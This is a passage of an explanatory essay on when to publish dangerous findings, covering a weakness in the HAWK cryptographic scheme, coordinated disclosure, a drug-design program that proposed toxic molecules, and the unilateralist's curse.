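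The decision would have been much harder if millions of devices had relied on HAWK. Suppose replacing it everywhere took five years and criminals would have found the weakness after two. Immediate publication would expose people for up to five years, while secrecy would expose them for three, if companies could replace HAWK in secret. They probably couldn't, because few companies will replace a working system without knowing why. Software researchers usually compromise by first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a deadline.

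That compromise fails when the weakness can't be fixed. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a program for designing medicines could be made to propose 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. We can't make the human body resistant to them. The researchers published a warning but withheld the molecules, which seems the best option in a case like this.

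Withholding a finding also requires everyone who has it to agree. If five laboratories make the same dangerous discovery and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The problem gets worse as models make discoveries easier, since more groups will have each finding.

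Explanations can be more dangerous than answers. People only need to know that a cryptographic scheme is weak to stop using it, but if they understand why, they can look for the same weakness in other schemes, which helps both defenders and attackers. Researchers can sometimes warn users without revealing the attack, by solving a public test problem that nobody could solve without a working attack. Anthropic's researchers broke a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had set as a challenge. For a deployed scheme, publishing only the solution could have shown users that they needed to replace it.
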